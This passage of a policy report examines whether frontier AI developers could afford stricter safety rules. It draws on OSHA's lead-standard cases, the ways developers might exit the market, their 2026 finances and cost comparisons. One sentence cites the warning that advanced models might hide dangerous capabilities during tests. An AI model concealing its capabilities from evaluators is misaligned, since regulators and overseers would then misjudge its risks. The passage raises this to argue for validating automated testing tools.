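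Granting relief to a company that neglected safety would reward neglect. A small company has a better claim to relief if it is also less dangerous. A foundry with few workers usually is, but a small AI developer may be as dangerous as a large one. Relief for a company that is already failing would probably only delay its closure. A regulator who attributes that closure to the rule overstates the rule's burden.

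In *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, Driesen (2005) defends feasibility limits partly because closures harm employees, who lose their jobs whether or not the owner neglected safety. This concern matters less in AI because a frontier developer's researchers would probably find other work quickly.

OSHA's usual ratios do not work well for companies that lose money, as *American Iron and Steel Institute v. OSHA* (D.C. Circuit, 1991), a later case about the lead standard, showed. One maker of leaded steel had lost $13.2 million in 1987, and OSHA calculated that compliance would cost between 2.9 and 5.6 percent of that loss. It reasoned that steelmakers already absorbing such losses would not drop the product because of a small increase in them. That reasoning is sensible for a product that made up only about 0.8 percent of sales, but it would be perverse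 as a general test, because a rule would look more affordable the more a company lost. A $100 million security program would be 10 percent of a developer's $1 billion loss but only 2 percent of a $5 billion one.

### The looser lead limit for small foundries

The 1991 case also shows OSHA trying to save one group of marginal firms without relaxing a standard for everyone. Employers had to meet the lead standard's limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter through engineering controls, such as ventilation, and safer working methods. In 1989, OSHA found that nonferrous foundries, which cast metals such as brass and bronze, had the technology to do this, but that those with fewer than 20 employees could not afford it. Most of these small foundries could not raise their prices, and for many the cost exceeded their profits.

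OSHA expected the limit to close between 42 and 57 percent of the small foundries, although some would have closed anyway. Small foundries made up 60 percent of the industry, so OSHA concluded that the limit was economically infeasible for the industry as a whole. In January 1990, it kept the limit of 50 for large foundries and required small ones to reach only 75 with engineering controls and working methods.

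Officially, the workers in small foundries kept the same level of protection. OSHA (1990) explained in a letter that August that small foundries had to use respirators to make up the difference between 75 and 50. OSHA had kept the limit but relaxed the expensive method of reaching it, though respirators protect workers only if they fit and people wear them.

At 75 micrograms, OSHA expected about 138 of 736 small foundries (19 percent) to close. The outlook had improved partly because the limit was looser and partly because OSHA had examined new data from its inspections. Many readings were below 100 micrograms, several were above 200, and few were in between, because some foundries had the dust under control while others had hardly tried. OSHA estimated that only 259 of the 736 would have to spend anything on controls, and that reaching 75 would cost them little more than reaching 100 or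 150.

The old limit was 200 micrograms, so many of the foundries facing large compliance costs were probably already violating it. These small foundries were also the laggards McGowan had described. A looser new limit would have saved them little, because most of the cost came from getting the lead under control at all.

OSHA estimated that ventilation would cost small foundries less than large ones for the same airflow. For each cubic foot of air moved per minute, it estimated a cost of $15 in large foundries, $7 in most small ones and $4 in those with fewer than ten employees, which needed less ductwork. The trade association objected that small buildings would need structural changes, but the court found no evidence that these would cost small foundries more. Thin profits seem to have been a bigger problem for small foundries than an inability to spread fixed costs.

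Setting the line at 20 employees also involved some guesswork. Eight of the 14 inspection files OSHA used to study small foundries came from foundries with 20 to 30 employees. OSHA said these foundries used much the same technology and processes as slightly smaller ones, and the court accepted this. A foundry with 22 workers had to meet the stricter requirement, even though OSHA had used foundries like it as evidence of what small ones could do.

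### How the court judged the closures

The D.C. Circuit upheld both limits. The 138 foundries were about 11 percent of all foundries (assuming the 736 small ones were 60 percent of the total), but they had only 4 percent of the industry's capacity, or 6 or 7 percent by a more pessimistic estimate. The court thought OSHA was clearly correct that losses on this scale would not damage competition. It cited its earlier approval of the lead limit for battery makers. As many as 200 small producers might close under that limit, but at least 30 larger ones, with 90 percent of the market, would remain.

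These rulings suggest that capacity and market share matter more than the number of companies. They don't settle the point, because the foundries' trade association disputed OSHA's cost estimates but did not directly challenge its conclusion about competition.

Copper recyclers also wanted a looser limit. Only five were left, down from 20 in 1965. OSHA refused because each had more than 150 workers and the industry had no small-business segment. Compliance would take almost 40 percent of the five companies' combined profit, or 25 percent after tax relief, but OSHA considered this affordable over five years, and the court agreed. A size-based limit would be just as hard to justify for frontier AI if every developer were large, even if their finances differed widely.

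Makers of brass and bronze ingots got relief only after winning in court. OSHA had judged the finances of the 16 producers from a sample of 60 companies in a broader category. The industry's own figures covered 11 of the 16, which together had lost money in three of the previous four years. The court rejected OSHA's finding because the agency had dismissed these figures as incomplete and then relied on worse ones. As part of a settlement, OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1995) set a limit of 75 micrograms for the industry and gave it six years from the end of the court's stay to comply. OSHA did not claim that producers could afford to meet this limit in two especially dusty operations. The producers therefore had until at least late 2001 to comply with a standard issued in 1978.

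### More time, shared equipment and subsidies

A later deadline lowers the real cost of a purchase. At 7 percent interest, a company that must spend $1 million in five years needs to set aside about $713,000 today. It may also be able to install the equipment when it would have replaced its old machinery anyway. OSHA planned to re-examine the small foundries' limit after three years, two years before their deadline, so that it could respond if the damage was worse than expected. The court called this prudent. In AI, five years could cover several generations of models, so a review after six months might be more useful.

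Regulators can also relax a requirement for one operation without changing the company's other duties. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, when the agency regulated cadmium, it set a looser engineering limit for an industry if compliance would otherwise have cost 20 percent or more of its profit, with respirators making up the difference. An AI regulator might similarly require the strictest security only for a developer's most capable model and allow cheaper protections for older, weaker ones.

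Companies can reduce their fixed costs by sharing equipment. Suppose a data center secure enough for frontier models costs an extra $100 million a year to protect. Five developers that rented space in the same one would each pay $20 million a year, instead of the $100 million each would pay to protect its own. The security could be as good or better. However, a thief who broke in might get five companies' weights instead of one company's, and the owner of the building would have power over all its tenants.

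A subsidy also keeps the standard intact, because someone else pays for compliance. If a regulator gave the money to the company with the least cash, it would often be paying for past neglect. The regulator could reduce this problem by providing the safeguard directly, such as free testing by government staff, or by lending the money and requiring repayment if investors later sold the company at a profit.

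### How often do predicted closures happen?

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared forecasts for eight OSHA standards with what happened afterwards. The table shows three of the health standards that people had expected to be especially burdensome.

| Standard | Expected cost | Estimated actual cost | Effect on companies |
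|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228 million to $278 million | Little sign of financial strain |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Modest, including for small mills |
| Lead in recycling smelters, 1978 | $150 million in equipment | At most about $20 million | Many small smelters left the industry |

The vinyl chloride industry complied within 18 months of the rule, although opponents had suggested that it would threaten most of the companies it covered. A new production process, which a company brought to market within a year of the rule, helped the industry comply. Cotton mills cut dust partly because they replaced old machinery to raise output.

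Companies may spend little on a rule because they have not fully complied with it, not because compliance is cheap. Most of the lead smelters relied on respirators and better hygiene instead of buying all the ventilation OSHA had expected, and by 1994 the lead in their plants' air was still well above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that many more would have closed or merged if they had spent what OSHA predicted.

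It is also unclear how many of the smelters that closed did so because of the lead standard. The price of lead had fallen sharply after 1979, and the smelters were also paying to comply with EPA's pollution rules. The copper recyclers had a similar dispute over the closure of their largest plant, United States Metals Refining Company. The company had spent $12 million on meeting the old 200-microgram limit and committed another $13 million, and the industry blamed the limit for the closure. OSHA had evidence that weak demand and competition from imports and substitutes had also hurt the company, and the D.C. Circuit let the agency conclude that the limit was not the cause.

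The research office concluded that standards OSHA had called feasible usually proved to be so, with a few exceptions. It studied only eight cases, and the lead limit for small nonferrous foundries was not among them, so its findings cannot confirm the forecast of 138 closures. In *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections of the Benefits of New Safety Standards*, Seong and Mendeloff (2004) note that the few studies of actual costs found overestimates more often than underestimates. They found that OSHA had also overestimated how many deaths each of six safety standards would prevent. If costs and benefits both tend to be lower than forecast, cheaper compliance alone doesn't show that a rule was better value than expected.

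A company can also survive by giving up the regulated activity. Under the chromium rule, compliance costs exceeded OSHA's profit screen in 22 industries, but in many of them the welding or plating that made compliance expensive was so rare that OSHA thought companies could stop doing it. By that reasoning, a technology company that stopped training frontier models and kept its other businesses would have adapted successfully. The effect on public safety would depend on what happened to the models it had already trained.

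### Where the chips, staff and weights go

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The lead rulings did not involve a hazard that, like a model, could be copied and outlive the company, so their lessons for AI have to be inferred. A hypothetical developer rents its chips from a cloud company and sells access to its model without publishing the weights. A new rule would require it to spend $100 million a year on security, and it does not have the money. It could leave frontier development in several ways.

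| Form of exit | Chips | Staff | Weights | Probable effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or merger | Buyer takes over the lease | Most join the buyer | Buyer | Moves, and may fall |
| Hiring deal | Lease shrinks or ends | A rival takes the best | Old company, and perhaps a copy at the rival | Grows at the old company |
| Building on another company's model | Lease shrinks | Training specialists leave | Old model remains in storage | Falls if the storage is secure |
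| Retreat below a legal threshold | Little change | Little change | Developer | May not change |
| Relocation abroad | Developer rents new ones | Some move | Developer, outside the country | Moves beyond the regulator's reach |
| Release of the weights | Lease ends | Scatter | Anyone | Grows, and is hard to reverse |

A sale is probably the safest of these if the buyer already has good security. It could also close a gap in the state AI laws, because a start-up too small for the full duties would have to meet them once a large company bought it. But a developer that is running out of money may have to accept the highest bid, whoever makes it. The buyer may also use the new staff and chips to train a more dangerous model sooner.

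In a hiring deal, a rival recruits the founders and leading researchers, and perhaps pays for a license to use the technology, without buying the company. The old company still has the weights but may no longer have enough engineers to protect them. If the license includes a copy of the weights, thieves could steal them from either company. The rival has not acquired control, so its revenue probably wouldn't count in determining the old company's duties under the state laws. A regulator might not notice the exit, since the old company would still be in business.

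A developer that builds its products on another company's model resembles the small foundries that OSHA thought might switch to lead-free metal, because it no longer creates the hazard itself. But it becomes a customer of a company that still trains frontier models, and its payments help fund the next model. A flaw in the supplier's model would also affect both companies' users.

Dropping below a threshold is less reassuring. The lead standard let employers use respirators instead of most engineering controls if workers were over the exposure limit on 30 or fewer days a year, and a foundry that qualified had less lead to control. But a developer that used distillation to get under the 10^26 threshold would escape the state laws while keeping the same staff and chips and posing much the same danger.

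Moving abroad would not necessarily free a developer from American law. A large developer that moved would probably have to give up its customers in New York and Illinois to escape those states' filing requirements. It could still sell elsewhere, and moving its model weights would take far less time than moving a factory. The copper recyclers faced a milder version of this problem, because dealers would have exported their scrap if the recyclers had paid less for it to offset compliance costs.

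Publishing the weights is the worst outcome if the model is dangerous, because nobody can recall every copy and users can try to remove the safeguards. An expensive security rule might encourage publication. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and that requirement would not cover weights they had published. Investors and lenders would normally object to publication, since the weights may be the company's most valuable asset, but they would have less reason to once they had given up hope of a sale. The founders might also want their work to outlive the company. A regulator could remove this incentive to publish by requiring a model to pass the same safety tests before its weights are released, regardless of its developer's finances.

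If a developer leaves the market soon after a new rule takes effect, the regulator should not assume that the rule was responsible. The developer might already have lost its customers, funding or best researchers.

### Duties for a developer that is closing

A fine has little effect on a company with no money. The California act's maximum of $1 million per violation might worry a healthy start-up, but a bankrupt one would probably pay only part of it, if anything. Rules on how a developer closes therefore have to take effect while it can still act, or bind whoever takes over its property.

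The simplest such rule would require the developer to notify the regulator before it closed, sold its weights or cut its security staff below a certain level. The last condition would also apply to a hiring deal. The developer would then have to keep guarding the weights until it transferred them to an approved holder or deleted them. The duty should pass to any new holder. California's act applies to companies that train frontier models, so it might not cover an investor who had never trained a model but bought the weights at a bankruptcy sale.

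A regulator could easily order a developer to delete a model's weights, but it would be hard to verify that no copies remained, because the developer might have forgotten a backup or a former employee might have kept a copy. Investigators might also need the weights if the model had already caused harm. In that case, a government laboratory or another secure developer could hold them. Creditors would lose money if the regulator destroyed an asset they expected to sell. If the law provided for deletion in advance, they could at least account for that risk before lending.

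Someone would also have to pay for security while a developer was closed. A regulator could require each developer to deposit the money before training a model. If security during a two-year closure would cost $20 million a year, the deposit would be $40 million, and at 7 percent interest it would cost the developer $2.8 million for each year it was held. This would add to small developers' fixed costs and could push some of them out of the industry. Many of the small lead smelters that left their industry had faced liability for future cleanups as well as the cost of OSHA's rules. The regulator could limit the burden by basing the deposit on the results of safety tests, so that a developer whose model posed little danger would deposit little or nothing.

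## Could frontier AI developers afford stricter safety requirements?

The largest developers could probably afford more testing, outside audits and extra safety staff without much difficulty. Very strict security or a long delay could strain even them, and a small developer might be unable to pay for any of these measures out of its revenue. Outsiders now know a fair amount about the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic but much less about what safety measures cost, so cost estimates rely on comparisons with other industries and on hypothetical examples.

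### What developers earn and lose

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026) reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A US prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but the half-year figures can be unaudited.

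OpenAI is still a private company, and most of its known financial figures come from leaks. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and lost about $38.5 billion. He had seen the audited accounts, which he says the Financial Times independently verified. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives revenue of $13.07 billion and a loss of $21 billion. The smaller loss appears to be spending minus revenue, and the other $17.5 billion or so presumably came from accounting charges outside the ordinary business.

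OpenAI's 2026 figures are less reliable because reporters got them from an investor presentation or from unnamed sources. The table uses the figures from the investor presentation, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | About $21 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
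| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Press reports of an investor presentation |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Half-year accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.6 billion | Company statement |

The table leaves out net losses because they can badly mislead a regulator. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss was so large mainly because the company had become more valuable. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

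OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report based on unnamed sources. It also expected its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If that forecast is right, a safety program that looks expensive today would look much cheaper relative to its revenue within a year, but a regulator would be taking a risk by relying on the forecast.

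Developers also quote an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate in October was about $50 billion, about $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier. The higher figure may be a forecast mistaken for a result, since The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes $50 billion as the current rate and $70 billion as OpenAI's projection for the end of the year. The difference is large enough to change the outcome of a test. OSHA's revenue screen is 1 percent, and a $600 million safety program would be 1.2 percent of $50 billion but less than 0.9 percent of $70 billion.

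Google and Meta can pay for safety out of their advertising profits, so the main question for them is whether the regulator may count the whole group's money. But even rich groups now look for outside funds. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed on a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Much less is public about the finances of Mistral in France or DeepSeek in China, so a regulator that wanted to include them in an industry-wide test would probably have to ask them for their accounts.

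### What safety measures might cost

The cost of a new rule depends on what a developer already does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) discusses requiring developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence might include tests for dangerous capabilities and reports from outside experts who tried to misuse the model. Developers would have to pay for the documentation, and they may also have to pay for better risk management. A developer that already manages risk well would pay only for the documentation, which templates could make cheaper.

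Buhl and colleagues think that frontier developers can probably afford to make safety cases, since only fairly rich companies can train frontier models. That assumption is reasonable for today's frontier companies, but it becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper. It is also little evidence that developers could afford requirements that cost far more than a safety case.

Compliance costs in other industries give a rough idea of what frontier AI developers might spend. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites a study that found the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on tasks related to regulation. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If each cost the company $1 million a year, 1.34 percent of the total would be $71 million, or about 0.1 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

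Banks may be a better comparison, because governments supervise them closely. O'Keefe and Frazier note that HSBC once estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on preventing financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. Spending $800 million a year would take about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate and 2 percent of OpenAI's. Both companies could probably afford this, though it would add to OpenAI's large loss.

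Nuclear power is the most worrying comparison. Quality rules add an estimated 23 percent to the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent to the cost of steel. Security for model weights could raise computing costs in a similar way if a developer had to use specially guarded data centers and approved equipment. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. An extra 23 percent would have cost it about $2.1 billion, and an extra 41 percent about $3.7 billion, which is almost all the cash its operations brought in. AI security may turn out to be nothing like nuclear construction, but the calculation shows why a percentage added to computing costs matters much more than the price of an audit.

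Governments sometimes publish cost estimates when they consider a new law. California estimated that initial compliance with its consumer privacy act would cost about $55 billion, spread over a very large number of companies. The governor vetoed a bill on AI companion chatbots for children, an earlier version of which would have created a standards board costing the state between $7.5 million and $15 million a year. That figure excludes the companies' compliance costs. A regulator applying a feasibility test needs to know those costs, both in total and for each developer.

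Developers might also have to pay for the regulator, as large ones must in New York and Illinois. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on requiring government approval before a frontier model's release, suggests fees like those that drug and device makers pay to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. In 2024, such fees covered $2.4 billion of the agency's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. The agency oversees about 30,000 medical products, so an AI regulator would need far less. If its budget were a tenth of that $4.6 billion and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $92 million a year, or 18 percent of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $500 million.

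### The price of delay

Waiting for permission can cost much more than applying for it. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report on the environmental studies that American agencies must complete before major federal projects. The average study took 1,675 days, over four and a half years, but cost only $250,000 to $2 million to prepare.

OpenAI has accepted some delay for safety reasons. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI's revenue still grew by about 50 percent in the quarter that included the training pause. In October the company released a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of two of its other models.

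A leading developer can therefore survive a short pause and the loss of a planned release, even while losing more than $10 billion a quarter. Outsiders cannot tell how much this cost OpenAI. Its revenue might have grown faster without the pause, and the quarter ended before GPT-6.1 Astra was due, so the results don't reflect any sales lost from that model. OpenAI also chose what to pause and when to resume. A developer waiting for a regulator's decision would have less control over its plans, and a year without a new model would be much harder to survive than two weeks without one kind of training.

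Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent from the day of its release. With revenue at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, a three-month delay would cost the company about $1.7 billion in sales, less what it saved by not serving the extra customers. If some of those customers signed long contracts with a rival instead, the loss would continue after the release.

Fixed costs make waiting more expensive. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity is available. If a pause in training left a fifth of that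 capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $620 million a month. It could reduce this waste by using the chips to serve customers, if demand were high enough.

A delay costs each developer less if its rivals have to wait too, because customers have fewer alternatives. Anthropic seems to share this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a sign that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. A regulator should therefore be careful with a developer's estimate of the cost of delay, because an estimate that assumes the developer would wait alone is too high for a rule that binds all its competitors.

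### Three invented developers

This invented example shows how a safety rule could affect three different developers. The required tests, audits, security and safety staff cost each developer $200 million a year plus 2 percent of its computing spending. Developer A is very large, B is smaller but growing fast, and C has only begun to sell its products.

| Developer | Revenue | Computing | Cost of the package | Share of revenue |
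|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $40 billion | $1 billion | 1.7% |
| B | $5 billion | $8 billion | $360 million | 7.2% |
| C | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $220 million | 44% |
| All three | $65.5 billion | $49 billion | $1.58 billion | 2.4% |

The total cost is 2.4 percent of industry revenue, above OSHA's 1 percent screen, so a regulator would have to study the industry more closely. But that figure doesn't describe any of the three developers well. It is fairly close to A's burden because A makes more than 90 percent of the sales. If C closed, the industry's figure would fall only to 2.1 percent.

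The fixed $200 million accounts for most of C's difficulty because it equals 40 percent of C's revenue. The rest of the package costs every developer 2 percent of its computing budget, but this is a larger share of revenue for young companies. C spends twice its revenue on computing, so it would pay 4 percent of its revenue, compared with 1.3 percent for A.

The results are less extreme when calculated from real figures for the two largest independent developers. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). At that rate, the package would cost it $600 million a year, or just under 0.9 percent of revenue. OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in total in the same quarter, if the figures for its revenue and operating loss are correct. Even if all of that had gone on computing, the package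 would cost OpenAI less than $1.9 billion a year, or 4.7 percent of its revenue. That would add about 4 percent to the cash it expected to burn in 2026.

These two percentages are not quite comparable. According to a Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept 30 percent of each sale and Anthropic counted only the remainder, the package would cost it 1.04 percent of revenue instead of 0.88 percent. The change in accounting alone would put Anthropic over OSHA's screen.

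Adding up the industry's revenue would also count some money twice, because developers buy from one another. When Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, both companies count the same customers' money as revenue. At $3.1 billion a month, this one contract could add about $37 billion a year to the industry's total and make every safety rule look more affordable. A regulator would have to subtract such payments first. Few of the industries OSHA regulates have probably had this problem on such a scale.

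### When a company loses money by choice

A profit screen assumes that a company is trying to make a profit now. Frontier developers often spend heavily in the hope of much larger sales later, so a loss may reflect their plans more than their ability to pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could have eliminated its $567 million operating loss by spending about 11 percent less on computing, assuming its contracts allowed this and its sales did not suffer. It would then have failed the profit screen because its profit would have been close to zero, whereas its actual loss gave no meaningful ratio. Its ability to pay for safety would have been much the same in both cases.

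OpenAI had less choice, because it could have broken even only by cutting its spending by more than half, and some of that money went on serving existing customers. Even spending on future models may not be wholly voluntary. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up the development of better AI. A developer in that position can reduce its current losses only by putting its future business at risk.

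A developer's cash shows whether it could cover the initial costs of stricter safety requirements. In June 2026, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than 200 times the yearly cost of the hypothetical package. But it also had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's count. Those payments are spread over years, and future sales should cover many of them. Still, Anthropic may need some of its cash to pay suppliers, so a regulator who treated all $131.7 billion as spare could overestimate what the company can afford.

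Another measure of what a developer can afford is how much money it can raise. Anthropic's public share sale and a private sale alongside it brought in more than $107 billion, including about $2 billion that went to the founders for their own shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised $11 billion in the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. The full $20 billion would cover less than half of the cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026.

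Past fundraising is a weak guide to future fundraising because investors can change their minds quickly. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion. By early November, after technology shares fell, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. The sale still went well, but a developer that needed money in a worse month might have failed to raise it. A strict new rule could also deter investors, which might reduce the ability to pay that the regulator was trying to measure.

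The regulator could instead compare the cost of safety with a developer's computing budget. This ratio shows roughly how much research and service the developer would have to give up, and the regulator can use it whether the company makes a profit or a loss. The next table shows all these measures for the invented developers A, B and C. The calculations use assumed cash holdings of $50 billion, $20 billion and $4 billion, and assumed fundraising over the past year of $30 billion, $15 billion and $3 billion.

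| Cost of the package as a share of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.7% | 7.2% | 44% |
| Computing budget | 2.5% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Cash | 2.0% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Money raised in the past year | 3.3% | 2.4% | 7.3% |

C has enough cash to pay for the package for many years if it spends on nothing else, though it looks close to ruin if the regulator uses revenue. If C burns $1 billion a year on other things, its cash will last four years without the package and about three years and three months with it. The package might force C to look for new investors sooner, but C would be far from immediate closure. B looks worse off than A by revenue but slightly better off by cash.

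A developer could exploit weaknesses in each measure. A company can lower its cash balance by paying suppliers early, or raise its computing budget by signing a larger contract. The time until the cash runs out is probably the most useful figure for a developer that is losing money, because it reflects both spending and savings. But the regulator would have to check the developer's spending forecast, and should ask which spending the company could postpone.

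### Combining every developer's best practices

What some developers have already promised can help show whether stricter safety is possible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

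The researchers then took the highest score any company had earned on each criterion. A developer that adopted all the practices behind these scores would earn 54 percent overall, three times the median. Scores differed widely across the four parts of the assessment.

| Part of the framework | All leading practices together | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
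| Treatment of risks, such as security and safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer commits to a measure, others find it harder to call it impractical. A shortage of money is a particularly poor explanation for the low governance scores. One criterion was having a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on it in a year when it lost $8.1 billion on its operations, while Microsoft, one of the world's most profitable companies, scored 25 percent. The median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors. Appointing an executive and a few auditors would cost very little compared with a computing budget of several billion dollars.

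The 54 percent figure is weaker evidence about expensive measures. The study assessed what companies had written, so a developer could earn points for a commitment it later failed to keep. The study also did not measure what the commitments would cost. Each leading practice might be affordable by itself even if the whole set is not. For example, if ten developers each spent $100 million a year on a different safeguard, a developer that adopted all ten would need $1 billion a year.

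The lowest scores may also have little to do with money. A developer that adopted every leading practice would still score only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risks, and no company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can copy governance from older industries, whereas some methods for analyzing AI risk may still be under development. Gaps in those methods are closer to problems of technological feasibility, though a rich developer could pay for research that might close them.

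### Waiting for AI to make compliance cheaper

Safety rules may become cheaper to follow as AI systems take on some of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to test other models, report the results, watch for safety incidents and notify regulators when one occurs. The two usually disagree about how readily to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the trade-off between regulating early and regulating late.

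O'Keefe and Frazier propose that a legislature pass a safety law now but attach an "automatability trigger", so that the duties begin only when AI tools have cut the cost of compliance below a set level. Developers would know in advance what the law would require, and companies would have a reason to build the tools. They also think automation would reduce the advantage large firms have over start-ups in bearing compliance costs.

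In the example of the three invented developers, AI could make the requirements more affordable for start-ups, up to a point. If $150 million of the $200 million fixed cost pays for tests, reports and monitoring, and AI cuts that part by 90 percent, C's annual cost would fall from $220 million to $85 million, or from 44 to 17 percent of its revenue. A's would fall only from $1 billion to $865 million, because most of its cost depends on how much computing it buys.

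The legislature would still have to choose whether the trigger depends on the industry's total cost or on each developer's own cost. In this example, automation would lower the industry's total cost from 2.4 to 1.8 percent of revenue. A trigger set at 2 percent of industry revenue would then start the duties for every developer, including C. If the law instead required each developer's own cost to fall below 2 percent of its revenue, A would already have been covered before automation, and B and C would remain exempt after it.

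Automation would not remove every compliance cost. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks AI will bring it close to zero. An AI system could write an audit report in minutes, but a developer would still have to guard its data centers and might still lose sales while it waited for approval. If those are the largest costs for frontier developers, safety duties that start only once the total cost of compliance falls below a set level might never start.

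Tools that make compliance cheaper are also of little use if they are unreliable. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced models might hide dangerous capabilities during tests. A developer that used one of its own models to test another might save money but miss those capabilities. The regulator would need to compare the tools with human testers before accepting that the cost of complying properly had fallen.

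The most serious difficulty is that the duties might begin too late. An AI system that can test models and write reports without much help may itself be capable of causing serious harm, and developers might build one before anyone has shown that automated compliance works. The law would then impose no duties when people most needed protection. A legislature could limit this risk by setting a deadline after which the duties apply regardless of cost, or by imposing the inexpensive duties immediately and using the trigger only for testing and reporting that AI could plausibly take over.

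## How has the test worked in other industries with few companies?

In the American car industry, regulators have often set standards that the weakest large company could meet. Judge McGowan's example of a carmaker that could delay a rule by falling behind came from a 1973 dispute over exhaust emissions. The same problem arose with fuel economy standards in the 1980s.

### The 1975 deadline for cleaner cars

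In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in car exhaust by at least 90 percent by the 1975 model year. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, had warned that the law "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017). Congress let the EPA suspend the limits for one year if, among other conditions, companies had tried in good faith to comply and the technology was not available.

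Ford, General Motors (GM), Chrysler, Volvo and International Harvester, a maker of trucks and farm machinery, applied for a suspension in 1972. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested about 500 vehicles, but only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the law required compliance. EPA refused the suspension because it predicted the companies could comply in time.

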